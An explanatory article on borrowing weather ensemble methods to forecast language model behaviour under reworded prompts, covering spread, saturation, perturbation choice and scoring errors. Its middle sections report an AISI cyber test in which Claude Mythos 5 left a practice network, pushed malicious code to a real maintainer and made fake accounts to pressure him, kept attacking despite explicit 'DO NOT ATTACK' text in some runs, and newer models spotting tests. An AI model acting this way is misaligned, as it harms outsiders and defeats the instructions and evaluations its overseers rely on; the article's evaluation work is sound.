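# Ensemble methods for forecasting language model behaviour under small input changes

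## How weather forecasters handle uncertainty, and what carries over to language models

Ensemble forecasting is a way to estimate how much to trust a prediction. Forecasters run one model many times from slightly different starting conditions, estimate the uncertainty from the spread of the results, and later check whether the spread matched the actual errors. Weather services have done this since the early 1990s.

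Something similar should be possible for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Anyone who evaluates such a system wants to know how it will behave when other people use it, such as how often it will help with a dangerous request or make up a reference. The usual test runs it on a fixed list of questions and reports a percentage. Rewording the questions can change that percentage, and the single figure doesn't show by how much. An evaluator using the forecasters' method would write several versions of each question, measure how much the behaviour changes between them, find out how far into a long run it stays predictable, and test the resulting estimate on fresh questions.

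### Why one weather forecast is not enough

A weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state and uses equations to step it forward in time. The estimate always contains errors, because instruments are imperfect and leave gaps, and small errors grow. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered this when he restarted a simulation from a printout. According to the American Physical Society, his computer's memory held the number .506127, but the printout showed .506, and he typed in the shorter number. The equations contained no randomness, so the rounding alone soon made the simulated weather completely different from the first run.

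Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, proved that a system whose states stay within fixed bounds and never settle into repeating themselves is unstable once start-up effects have died away, meaning that two states that differ imperceptibly can end up far apart. A toy example in the paper uses a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 if it is below one half, and otherwise doubles it and subtracts the result from 2. If the rule is applied repeatedly to two numbers a tiny distance ε apart, the gap doubles at each step, reaching 2ᵏε after k steps, for as long as it stays small. A starting difference of one millionth grows to the size of the whole interval in about twenty steps. Measuring the start ten times more accurately delays this by three or four steps.

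Errors in real chaotic systems rarely double so regularly, but on average a small error δ grows to about δe^(λt) after time t. The growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value indicates chaos. The error reaches size one after roughly ln(1/δ)/λ, so weather forecasts have a finite horizon however good the initial data, as Farid (2026) notes in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*.

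Lorenz could not tell how far ahead that horizon was for the real atmosphere, and he allowed for anything from a few days to a few centuries. He proposed testing a simulated atmosphere directly by running the model in pairs from nearly identical starting states and observing how the two runs diverged. He did this in *A study of the predictability of a 28-variable atmospheric model* (1965), using a model whose equations let disturbances of three different wavelengths interact.

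The separation eventually stops growing. *Forecast Error Growth*, a guide by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes a curve that climbs fastest at the beginning and levels off at the difference between two randomly chosen states of the atmosphere, called the saturation level. By then the forecast is no better than a guess, and it is worse than the climatological average, the long-run mean for the place and season. ECMWF (2015) puts the saturation level 41% above the error of that average. If the weather varies around its mean with variance σ², a forecaster who always quotes the mean has an average squared error of σ². Two unrelated states each have variance σ², so their squared difference averages 2σ², and the root-mean-square error is √2, or about 1.41, times as large. A detailed forecast therefore becomes worse than the average some time before its error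 saturates.

How soon this happens depends on what one is forecasting. ECMWF's guide gives about two days for small weather systems and fronts, four for cyclones and eight for the long planetary waves that set the general type of weather. Forecasters can therefore predict whether a week will be unsettled much further ahead than they can predict the hour a front will cross Paris.

### A working ensemble

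ECMWF started its ensemble in 1992 and now runs the model 51 times for each forecast. One run, the control forecast, starts from the best available estimate of the atmosphere. The other 50, the perturbed members, start from slightly altered versions of it. Some alterations come from singular vectors, which are the patterns of error that grow fastest, and some from estimating the starting state again with varied inputs. The members also receive random changes to the model's physics as they run, because the equations are approximations. These forecasts extend to day 15, according to ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide*. For days 16 to 42, ECMWF runs a separate ensemble, which has 100 perturbed members according to ECMWF's *IFS Documentation*.

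Perturbing the starting conditions gives each ensemble member slightly less skill than the unperturbed control, averaged over many occasions, as ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble* points out. But the members together give an estimate of uncertainty, which the control alone does not. If 20 of the 50 perturbed members predict gales on a coast, a forecaster can put the chance of gales at about 40%.

In their daily work, forecasters rely heavily on two numbers to summarise an ensemble: the mean of its members and their standard deviation, called the spread. According to ECMWF's *Ensemble mean and ensemble spread*, a larger spread means a larger expected error of the mean. This rule holds on average, so any one forecast may still turn out well or badly by chance. It also applies only to the mean, so the spread does not indicate the error of the control forecast, even when the control lies in the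 middle of the ensemble.

The same guide discusses a forecast for Scotland and northern England on 13 September 2017. Five days ahead, the control run showed a fairly deep depression there, with a central pressure of about 987 hectopascals. The ensemble mean showed only a broad trough of low pressure, probably because some members developed a depression and others did not. An average of such members may match no weather that could occur. The spread was 4 to 7 hectopascals, and two days later it was still 4 to 7, though over a smaller area. Spread normally shrinks as the date approaches, so ECMWF divides it by the average spread of the 30 most recent forecasts for the same place and lead time. Over those two days the ratio rose from between 1.2 and 1.8 to between 2.5 and 5, which is exceptional uncertainty for a three-day forecast.

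### What a language model does, and why its runs differ

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies. The context is everything the model has to work from at a given moment: the prompt, any earlier conversation or documents, and whatever the model has written so far. From the context the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A sampler converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random, and adds it to the context, and the calculation starts again for the next token. A token y with score z(y) has the probability

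P(y) = exp(z(y)/T) / Σ exp(z(v)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary and T is the sampling temperature. Suppose the two leading tokens have scores that differ by 1. At a temperature of 1 the leader is 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up, and at 0.5 it is 7.4 times as likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the sampler always takes the leader.

At any temperature above zero, two runs on the same prompt will usually differ, and since each token joins the context, an early difference affects everything after it. Some differences can remain even at temperature zero. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) cites work that traces them to rounding in the processors and to the way a server groups requests into batches. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a token's score, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the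 model picks.

Sampling noise is variation between runs on an identical input. Because of this noise, it makes sense to measure a behaviour rate, which is the probability, over repeated runs on one input, that the model shows a named behaviour such as refusing a request. A perturbation is a small change to the prompt or context, such as a rewording, that should not change which behaviour is right. An ensemble is a set of runs of the same model on perturbed versions of one input, and each version is a member. The spread is the standard deviation of the behaviour rate across members, and the range is the difference between the highest and lowest rates.

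Sampling noise and spread can look identical in an overall percentage. For example, two models might each refuse a request in 30% of runs over ten wordings. The first refuses 30% of the time on every wording, so its spread is zero and all its variation is sampling noise. The second always refuses three of the wordings and never the other seven, so its spread is 46 percentage points and it has no sampling noise. Someone testing a single wording would report 30% for the first model and either 0% or 100% for the second. The second model's average of 30% matches none of its members, much like the trough over Scotland.

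Many language models now work as agents. They search, run programs or edit files, receive the results as new context, and continue for many turns. In an evaluation, the harness is the software around the model, meaning the prompts, tools, limits and scoring.

### The correspondence

Jaca and colleagues list parallels between chaotic systems and language models, treating the prompt as the initial condition and each generated token as one time step. Forecasting requires some further parallels.

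| Weather forecasting | Language models | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state of the atmosphere | Prompt and context | Good, though text changes only in whole tokens |
| Error in measuring the starting state | Perturbation of the prompt or context | Weak: the evaluator decides which changes to include |
| Control forecast | Runs on the original prompt | Good, though the original wording has no special claim to be the best one |
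| Random changes to the model's physics | Random choice of tokens | Partial: both add noise during a run, but token sampling is part of the real system |
| Lead time in hours or days | Tokens, turns or actions since the start | Good |
| Climatology | Base rate: how often the behaviour occurs over all inputs of the kind studied | Good, once the evaluator has defined the kind |
| Difference between two random states of the atmosphere | Disagreement between two runs that have nothing in common but the kind of task | Good |
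| Observation of the weather that arrives | Behaviour on inputs not yet tried | Good, if those inputs resemble real use |
| Error in the weather model itself | None, unless version, harness or users differ in deployment | Weak |

The saturation calculation also applies to behaviours that either occur or do not. If the base rate is b, two unrelated runs disagree with probability 2b(1−b), which is again twice the variance. For a behaviour that occurs in 10% of cases, the saturation level is 18%. Two runs with a common start that disagree 18% of the time are therefore no more alike than unrelated runs, even though they agree 82% of the time.

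The closest parallel in weather forecasting to a language model ensemble is probably ECMWF's newer ensemble, which uses a machine-learned weather model. Every member runs the same model, and ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* attributes the spread in their forecasts only to perturbed starting conditions and random noise injected during the run. A language model's outputs under test vary for the same two reasons, because the prompts are reworded and the tokens are sampled.

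### Where the correspondence breaks

Air pressure can vary by arbitrarily small amounts, but the smallest edit to a prompt adds, removes or swaps a token, and there is no obvious sense in which one swap is a thousand times smaller than another. Jaca and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, by a random amount of fixed size. Nearby runs then separated in intermittent jumps, whereas in a textbook chaotic system the gap between them would grow smoothly.

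The discreteness of text does not by itself rule out the comparison with weather. Lorenz noted that a digital computer can also represent only a finite set of states, but he set the point aside because the set is so large. Tokens are much coarser, so a slight change in the scores usually leaves the chosen token, and therefore the text, unchanged. Occasionally it changes the token, and two different texts develop from there.

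*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) shows that a model's text can be predictable while its internal state is chaotic. The experiments feed the model's output back as a continuous blend of tokens, which makes Lyapunov exponents computable. In one case, with a small model under artificial steering, the most probable token followed the same seven-token cycle throughout 2,000 steps. But the exponent was 0.091 per step, which made the system chaotic by the usual definition and was enough to double a small difference in the internal numbers about every eight steps.

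Farid lists the growth exponent for ordinary generation, with discrete tokens, as something nobody has yet measured. Lorenz's proof can't replace that measurement because it depends on a bounded system coming back arbitrarily close to earlier states, whereas a language model's context keeps growing and, as Farid observes, never returns to an earlier state. An evaluator therefore has to find the predictability horizon by experiment. This horizon is the number of tokens, turns or actions after which disagreement between slightly perturbed runs reaches a stated fraction of the saturation level.

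The choice of perturbations is a more practical worry. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, designs its perturbations to be consistent with the uncertainty in its observations, so the accuracy of its instruments limits what a forecaster may try. Someone evaluating a language model knows the exact prompt but not how other people will phrase theirs, and no instrument provides a margin of error for that. The spread is therefore meaningful only relative to the changes the evaluator chose, and an evaluator who tries only typing errors may get a reassuringly small spread.

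*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) shows how much judgement goes into choosing a set of prompt variants. The study tested 15 small models under five kinds of variant: a paraphrase, reordered instructions, three worked examples, a changed output format and an implicit framing of the task. It left the format change out of its main measure, the gap between the best and worst accuracy, because on one benchmark the effect reflected the scoring software. That exclusion seems right, but adding three worked examples is arguably more than a small change, and a stricter evaluator would have dropped that variant too. A sample of real users' requests would be the closest equivalent to a measured error distribution, though this argument rests on an analogy with weather forecasting.

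A weather model only approximates the atmosphere, so its forecasts would go wrong even if they started from perfect data. Evaluators of language models avoid this kind of error, called model error, as long as they test the same system that is in use, because they run the system itself rather than an approximation of it. They can also run it a hundred times on the same input, whereas meteorologists can observe each day's weather only once.

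It comes back when the developer updates the model, when the users differ from those the evaluator had in mind, or when the harness changes. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) kept the model and the coding tasks fixed and compared the beliefs that agents reported under a plain harness with those under five others. On the study's distance measure, the gap was between 0.37 and 0.44 after one step and between 0.41 and 0.48 after twenty, with ups and downs in between. Unlike an error in the starting state of the atmosphere, which begins small and grows, this gap was almost at full size after the first step, so keeping runs short would do little to avoid it. Rewording prompts under a single harness would not reveal it, however many versions were tried.

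### The other meaning of "ensemble"

In machine learning, "ensemble" more often refers to combining several models or answers to get a better one. For example, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that averaging ten independent runs of a forecasting system built on GPT-5.1 lowered its Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, from 0.152 to 0.142. Averaging removes the variation between answers, but an evaluator who wants to know how one model behaves when the wording changes needs to measure that variation. An average would also misrepresent what users see, since most of them ask once.

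*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) comes closer because it studies spread and relates it to error. However, its ensemble members are separately trained models, so their disagreement reflects what training left undetermined. That disagreement could be large even if rewording the input never changed any single model's output. Meteorologists also combine different models, and their ensemble means tend to be more accurate than single members, so weather ensembles can serve both to improve accuracy and to estimate uncertainty. For a single deployed language model, these two purposes need separate measurements.

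### Steps that researchers have already tried

Varying the prompt and measuring the effect is the best-established part of the procedure. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) treats correctness as a distribution over equivalent wordings and recommends reporting reliable and latent capability alongside the average over paraphrases. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* measured both the effect of prompt changes and calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. However, these probabilities were the models' confidence in their own answers, not an evaluator's forecast of their behaviour.

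Researchers have also tracked runs as they diverge, both in the hidden states that Jaca and colleagues recorded and in the actions of agents, as in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026). Some have compared signs of uncertainty with actual failures. This is a form of verification, which means comparing forecasts with outcomes that were not used to make them. But in *Last Step Matters* (2026), which covers five models on long research tasks, every signal predicted failure only weakly until the agent had completed 80 to 90% of its run.

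As of early December 2026, no published work appears to have taken the spread in a model's behaviour across reworded prompts, issued it as a forecast of the model's behaviour on untried prompts, and then tested whether the spread was wide enough using the meteorologists' tools, rank histograms and the ratio of spread to error. Support for that part of the procedure comes from weather forecasting and from argument.

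## Choosing the behaviour, the input changes and the scoring

Before running an ensemble, an evaluator has to choose the behaviour to count, the inputs, the changes to make to them and the scoring rule. A poor choice on any of these can shift the result by tens of percentage points even though the model is the same. Writing down all four choices before the first run is safest, because someone who has seen the results can usually find a reason to drop those that don't fit.

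### The behaviour and the inputs it concerns

A behaviour can be an event, which either happens in a run or does not, or it can be a score. Events are easier to forecast because an event's rate is a probability that others can later compare with what happened. But forecasters must define exactly what counts as the event, as a cyber test from July 2026 illustrates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The exercise allowed internet access, and in the most serious run Mythos 5 went outside the practice network, submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person to accept it. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack because it reaches a target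 through software that the target uses.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises that offered a similar opportunity. They recorded which of five stages each run reached, from investigating an outside party to delivering malicious code. Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, created a fake identity in 27% of its 200 runs but tried to deliver code in 8%. Either action could reasonably define "acts against outsiders", so the choice of definition would change the measured rate more than threefold for the same runs.

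The scoring also needs to define a "no". Mythos 5 tried to deliver code in 60% of its runs. When it stopped short, its written reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account, whereas Claude Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. These cases are the same in a plain count, but a "no" that depends on an obstacle may become a "yes" once the obstacle is gone. Opus 4.8 also reached its context limit before the turn limit in 153 of its 200 runs, so some of its "no" results may be attacks it didn't have enough context to finish. Unfinished runs should therefore be scored separately.

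Scores give more detail than events but are harder to interpret. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, a study of reworded instructions, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model mark each reply from 1 to 100, with 30% of the mark for accuracy, 25% for relevance, 20% for completeness, 15% for clarity and 10% for practical value. A five-point fall could reflect a factual error or an untidy layout. The researchers also found that marks varied less between wordings when an instruction's average mark was high, which they called a scaling law. This is probably partly arithmetic, because an instruction can average close to 100 only if nearly all its versions score close to 100. Behaviour rates near 0% or 100% also have little room to vary, so comparing the spreads of a rare behaviour and a common one can mislead. An evaluator who needs a score can fix a threshold in advance and forecast how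 often replies fall below it.

The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of event. In AISI's original test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When AISI restarted the most serious run from just before the malicious submission, the model continued the attack every time. In the 100 simulated exercises, which began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the task, the rate was 60%. The three events are defined slightly differently, but the starting point probably explains much of the gap, since a run that starts just before an attack is far more likely to contain one.

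A usable description of the population gives the kind of task, where runs begin, the tools available and the state of any safeguards. AISI, for example, switched off the filters that normally block cyber misuse. The base rate has to come from the same population, because comparing runs that start just before an attack with a base rate for ordinary cyber exercises would make almost any model look alarming.

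### Kinds of small change

Xie and colleagues had a language model write ten new versions of each of 12,000 instructions, using five kinds of change: paraphrasing, adding unrelated background such as historical trivia, changing the tone to legal or casual, inserting hedges such as "roughly", and introducing typing errors and odd spacing. They then compared numerical representations of the texts and found that the five kinds moved a prompt in largely unrelated directions. The average cosine similarity between these directions was about 0.22, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones, so one kind of change is a poor substitute for another.

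The table adds three kinds of input change that evaluators often need: changes to the formatting, the order of instructions, and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's message.

| Change | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Answer options marked (1) and (2) instead of (A) and (B) | The scorer may not recognise answers in the new format |
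| Paraphrase | "Summarise this contract" becomes "Give me a summary of this contract" | A near-synonym may change the request |
| Order of instructions | The word limit comes before the task instead of after it | Words such as "only" may end up applying to something else |
| Tone | A formal request becomes a casual one | The tone may suggest a different kind of user |
| Typing errors | "diabetes" becomes "diabetees" | An error in a name or a dose changes a fact |
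| Irrelevant context | A paragraph of local history before the question | The addition may turn out to be relevant |
| System prompt | "Be concise" becomes "Keep answers short" | A reworded rule may permit more or less than before |

Formatting changes have produced the most striking results. Apollo Research's *We need a Science of Evals* cites a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues, which tested openly available models given a few worked examples in the prompt. Subtle changes in prompt formatting alone shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The same article cites a more ordinary case from Anthropic, in which changing the brackets around answer options or adding a space shifted accuracy by about 5 points.

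Irrelevant context can also lower performance. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) lists earlier results on clinical questions in which distracting sentences lowered performance by 20% for a Llama 2 model and 38% for a Mistral model, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less affected. It also reports that GPT-4's performance fell by about 2.8% when the answer options were reordered. All of these models are old now, so the figures are better evidence that the types of change differ in their effects than of how large the effects are today.

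The changes in the ensemble should match what will vary in use. If a company's software inserts the customer's question into a fixed template, the customer's spelling and tone will vary but the template will not. If customers write their own system prompts, those should vary as well. Mixing several kinds of change in one version imitates real use more closely, whereas changing one thing at a time shows which kinds affect the model's behaviour. An evaluator with enough budget can do both and report the results separately.

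### Checking that the meaning survives

A perturbation must not change what the right behaviour is, and measures of textual similarity are a poor way to check this. Xie and colleagues calculated how far each kind of rewriting moved the embedding of the whole prompt. Adding hedges moved it least, by about 0.07 on average, and typing errors moved it most, by about 0.36. A cut-off at 0.2 would therefore accept the typical hedged prompt and reject the typical misspelt one. Yet "use roughly 100 words" is a different request from "use 100 words", while most readers can tell what a misspelt word was meant to be.

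Alkaeed used a medical synonym tool and a similarity score to create new versions of exam questions. The method sensibly replaced "fever" with "pyrexia", but it also replaced "auscultation", which means listening to the sounds of the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it. Some of the paper's hand-picked examples are doubtful too. One turns "The physician recommends starting insulin therapy immediately" into "Immediately, the physician recommends initiating insulin therapy". Alkaeed counts this as preserving the meaning, but in the second sentence "immediately" describes when the physician makes the recommendation, and the treatment could start later.

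People who have not seen the model's replies can provide a better check. The evaluator first lists the facts that determine the right behaviour, such as quantities, negations, permissions and deadlines, and confirms that every version contains them. A reader then sees one version at a time, without the original, and states what a good reply would do. If this answer differs from the answer for the original prompt, the evaluator discards the version. A language model can screen a large set first, provided people check a sample of its decisions. This procedure follows from the definition of a perturbation, but its error rate is unknown.

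Rewordings can also push a model consistently one way without changing any fact. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, gave three small models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The sentence pairs stayed the same, but some prompts directed attention to support, some to contradiction and some to missing information. The choice of prompt measurably changed the models' judgements. To see whether the change went in the expected direction, the researchers calculated

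shift = P(answer c | prompt that emphasises c) − P(answer c | neutral prompt).

An evaluator can calculate this shift for each kind of change in an ensemble, averaged over many inputs. A shift near zero means that the rewordings scatter the behaviour around its original rate. A large shift means that the rewordings move the rate in one direction, so an ensemble with many of them will have a displaced average as well as a spread.

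Versions may also differ in how much they look like a test. In AISI's simulated exercises, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis of the replayed incident for a similar reason. Anthropic's newer models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also recognised more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had better values or were better at spotting tests. If one rewording makes a scenario look staged and another does not, that may explain some of the difference in behaviour.

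### When the change is a new fact

AISI's replays of the July incident changed the information the model had about its target, so they are a different kind of experiment from a perturbation ensemble. The researchers started from a summary of the model's work so far, which its software had produced through compaction, a routine step in long tasks. They cut the run just before the model submitted its malicious code and added statements to the summary indicating that the software project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They added an even number of these statements, from 0 to 16, chosen at random from a compatible set, and did 25 runs at each of the nine levels. Each run lasted up to 50 turns, and another program generated realistic results for the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

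Mythos 5 attacked in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the attack. With only about four clarifications, it answered in most of them that going ahead would harm a real person and fall outside the exercise.

In a perturbation ensemble, a constant rate is desirable because the right behaviour is also constant. Here the clarifications strengthened the case against attacking, so a well-behaved model would have attacked less as they accumulated. An evaluator who mistook them for rewordings would record a spread of zero and call Mythos 5 perfectly stable. Adding the explicit ban to the same ensemble would make the model look unstable, mostly because it obeyed the ban. With the ban, the attack rate fell from 100% to 12%, and treating those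 two conditions as two members gives a spread of 44 percentage points.

Both kinds of experiment are worth running. Changing a relevant fact tests whether the model responds to evidence, and the result is best plotted as a curve of behaviour against the strength of that evidence. The ensemble can then use several wordings of the same clarifications at each level of evidence. AISI's random choice of clarifications comes close to this, but its clarifications may have differed in persuasiveness as well as wording.

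The replays also show how easily loaded words can go unnoticed in a prompt. The original summary contained terms such as "persona" and "sim", which described a real person as simulated. The researchers replaced them with neutral terms in all their runs, including those with no clarifications. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means none of the replays measured the behaviour rate under the exact wording of the original incident.

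Even similar questions to the models produced different results. When asked whether attacking would harm a real person, six of the seven models compared often said yes in situations where they attacked. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answer and action only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A model can answer the two questions differently without contradicting itself, for example if it suspects that the maintainer is staged but expects other people to be hurt.

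### Random changes and fast-growing ones

Weather forecasters do not have to perturb at random. Singular vectors give them fast-growing disturbances, and so does a method called breeding, which begins with a random disturbance to the starting state. The forecaster runs the model for a few hours with and without the disturbance, subtracts one result from the other, shrinks the difference back to a small size and uses it as the next disturbance. Repeating this filters out the patterns that die away and leaves those that grow. With f_p for the disturbed forecast and f_u for the undisturbed one, each round produces

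new disturbance = s · σ · (f_p − f_u) / ‖f_p − f_u‖,

where σ is the normal variability of the quantity concerned, s sets the overall size, and the division by ‖f_p − f_u‖ removes whatever size the difference had reached. The result is a bred vector. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Huge ensembles*, used bred vectors with a machine-learned weather model because earlier work had found that ensembles built from simple random noise spread too little.

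Random noise did about as well as breeding in a later study, *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 50-member ensembles for two disasters of August 2022, the floods in Pakistan and the heatwave in China. They combined three machine-learned weather models with four ways of disturbing the starting state. Two used different kinds of smooth random noise, and two used versions of breeding, each with three rounds of six simulated hours. For extreme heat in China one day ahead, the model GraphCast with Gaussian noise scored about 0.94 for telling extreme days from others, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. ECMWF's purpose-built machine-learned ensemble scored 0.96.

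Globally, the choice of perturbation method explained less than 10% of the variation in forecast error, and the weather model explained most of the rest. The method mattered more for the spread, where it explained 30 to 50% of the variation for temperature, wind and rain one day ahead, but its share shrank in longer forecasts. Almeida and colleagues conclude that once noise is smooth in space and suitably scaled, its size matters more than its structure. They tuned the size separately for each method, and the best setting for one form of breeding was a tenth of that for Gaussian noise. This may explain part of the disagreement with earlier work, since badly scaled noise will produce a poor ensemble whatever its pattern.

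Breeding could be adapted to language models, though the argument for this rests on analogy. An evaluator would write a batch of small rewordings, run the model on each, keep those that changed its behaviour most, write new variations on them and repeat. But the evaluator couldn't shrink a rewording to a tenth of its size, and would have to limit the number of changed words instead. Almeida and colleagues also added each bred vector to one ensemble member and subtracted it from another, which kept the ensemble's average unchanged. This step doesn't carry over to text because a rewording has no opposite.

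The larger problem is that bred prompts would be a biased sample of the wordings people use. Breeding suits weather forecasting because the errors in a real starting state have been growing from one forecast cycle to the next, so bred vectors resemble them. No comparable process leads users to the wordings that change a model's behaviour most. An ensemble of bred prompts would therefore overstate how much the behaviour varies across users' wordings, and its average rate of the behaviour might be far from the rate users see.

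Breeding prompts would also favour some models over others. Almeida and colleagues note that bred vectors carry some of the structure of the forecasting model that produced them. Prompts bred on one language model would probably expose that model's weaknesses more than another's, so a comparison of the two would be unfair. Random draws from a stated set of changes are better for forecasting ordinary use, and a deliberate search for the worst prompt should have its own heading in the results.

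The size of the changes still needs tuning. Mahesh and colleagues set the size of their disturbances using weather from 2018, then tested the finished ensemble on 2020 and the summer of 2023. Evaluators can do the same for a language model by choosing the number and kind of edits with one set of prompts and running the final test on a separate set.

### Scoring errors that look like instability

A scorer that works for some wordings and fails for others can make a steady model look erratic. Suppose that the true behaviour rate is b, that the scorer misses a fraction m of the cases where the behaviour occurs, and that it wrongly reports a fraction f of the cases where it does not. The measured rate is then

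b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f.

If the scorer's miss rate m and false-report rate f are the same for every wording, the measured rate is wrong but hardly varies. If they differ between wordings, the measured rate varies even when the true rate b is constant. For example, if b is 80% and there are no false reports, a scorer that misses no cases on one wording and 82% of cases on another will return rates of 80% and about 14%.

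In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Ranit Karmakar and Jayita Chatterjee document a failure of almost exactly this size. They gave each of five small models 500 four-option science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark. Their scorer read only the first character of a reply. This worked for four kinds of prompt, where the models replied with a letter and accuracy averaged 80%. A fifth kind asked for step-by-step reasoning, so replies began with words such as "The" or "Let", and the scorer marked most of them wrong. Average accuracy fell to 14%. Each model lost between 72% and 88% of its score, and four of the five scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

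The researchers repaired the scoring in two ways without asking the model for new reasoning. Searching for phrases such as "the correct answer is B" recovered 93.8% of the lost accuracy on average. Adding "Final answer:" to the end of the existing reasoning and making the model produce a single letter recovered 102.7%, so accuracy ended slightly higher than on the other prompts, perhaps because the reasoning helped.

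The repairs disagreed noticeably on only one model. Qwen-2.5-7B sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit, so the search recovered 76.4% of the model's loss, while the forced letter recovered 99.9%. Even a repaired scorer can therefore have a weakness that affects one model more than the others.

Unreadable replies cause a similar problem that is harder to notice. When the researchers asked the models how confident they were, Mistral-7B gave a readable number only 0.2% of the time under one paraphrase on one benchmark, although it often did so under other wordings. Averaging over the wordings would hide this failure and drop a fifth or more of the replies. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting the share of unscorable replies for each version of the input and keeping the full text so that others can rescore it.

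In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from such errors. They tested seven models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used six benchmarks, three with multiple-choice questions and three with open answers, including mathematics problems and questions about stories. Each question appeared in 12 templates that differed in wording and answer format. They first scored the models in the usual way, comparing the probabilities a model assigned to the options for multiple choice and applying fixed matching rules to open answers. They then scored the replies again by having a language model judge whether each one meant the same as the correct answer.

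On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the templates was 28 percentage points under the usual scoring and half a point under the judge. The templates also ranked the four openly available models more consistently under the judge. The average rank correlation between two templates, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the mathematics problems, where the fixed rules already recognised equivalent expressions, it was 0.96 with either method. A fixed rule can therefore work as well as a judge if it recognises every form a correct answer may take.

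Judges need checking as well. Hua and colleagues compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as judges and found close agreement overall. But Gemini's accuracy varied by 2 points across templates when it judged its own answers, and by 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. As a precaution, people can score a sample of replies from every version, because a single sample for the whole experiment could miss a fault that affects one wording.

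### What remains when the scoring is sound

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. That seems right for average accuracy on their benchmarks, but their data show that changing the template can still change whether a model answers an individual question correctly. Human annotators checked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark in all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the replies were right in some templates and wrong in others. The share was 48% for GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The models always output their most probable token, so random sampling cannot explain the changes.

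Both results can hold because changes in opposite directions cancel out. On ARC-Challenge, 14% of Gemma-2's answers in the human sample changed with the template, yet its accuracy varied by only half a percentage point. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions, with 860 outcomes fixed and each of the other 140 a coin toss for every template, the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(140 × ¼), or about 6, which is 0.6 percentage points. Someone who compares models by their average score can ignore variation of that size, but changes in individual answers still matter to a user who asks one of those 140 questions and to an evaluator who wants to forecast a single dangerous behaviour.

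Rankings can also look steadier than they are if the models differ widely in ability. On GPQA Diamond, the judge's rankings had an average agreement of 0.90 across all seven models but only 0.50 across the four openly available ones. Wording affected the order of models of similar ability, which are often the ones people want to compare.

Xie and colleagues also found variation when a language model scored the answers, and some of it seems to come from vague requests. When a program rewrote coding requests to add technical terms and explicit instructions, variation in the scores fell by 40.7%. The tested model answered each version only once, so this figure reflects sampling noise as well as the effect of wording. The program also changed the meaning of some requests. For example, it turned "fix the code" into "debug the implementation based on syntax standards", which excludes faults unrelated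 to syntax.

Karmakar and Chatterjee found no statistically significant correlation between a model's size and the range of its accuracy across prompts. They compared ten models with between 1 and 7.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on five benchmarks, leaving out step-by-step prompts. The correlations lay between −0.24 and 0.47. When the task was to sort film reviews into positive and negative, the range was 8 points for Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 50 points for Mistral-7B, which is nearly twice the size.

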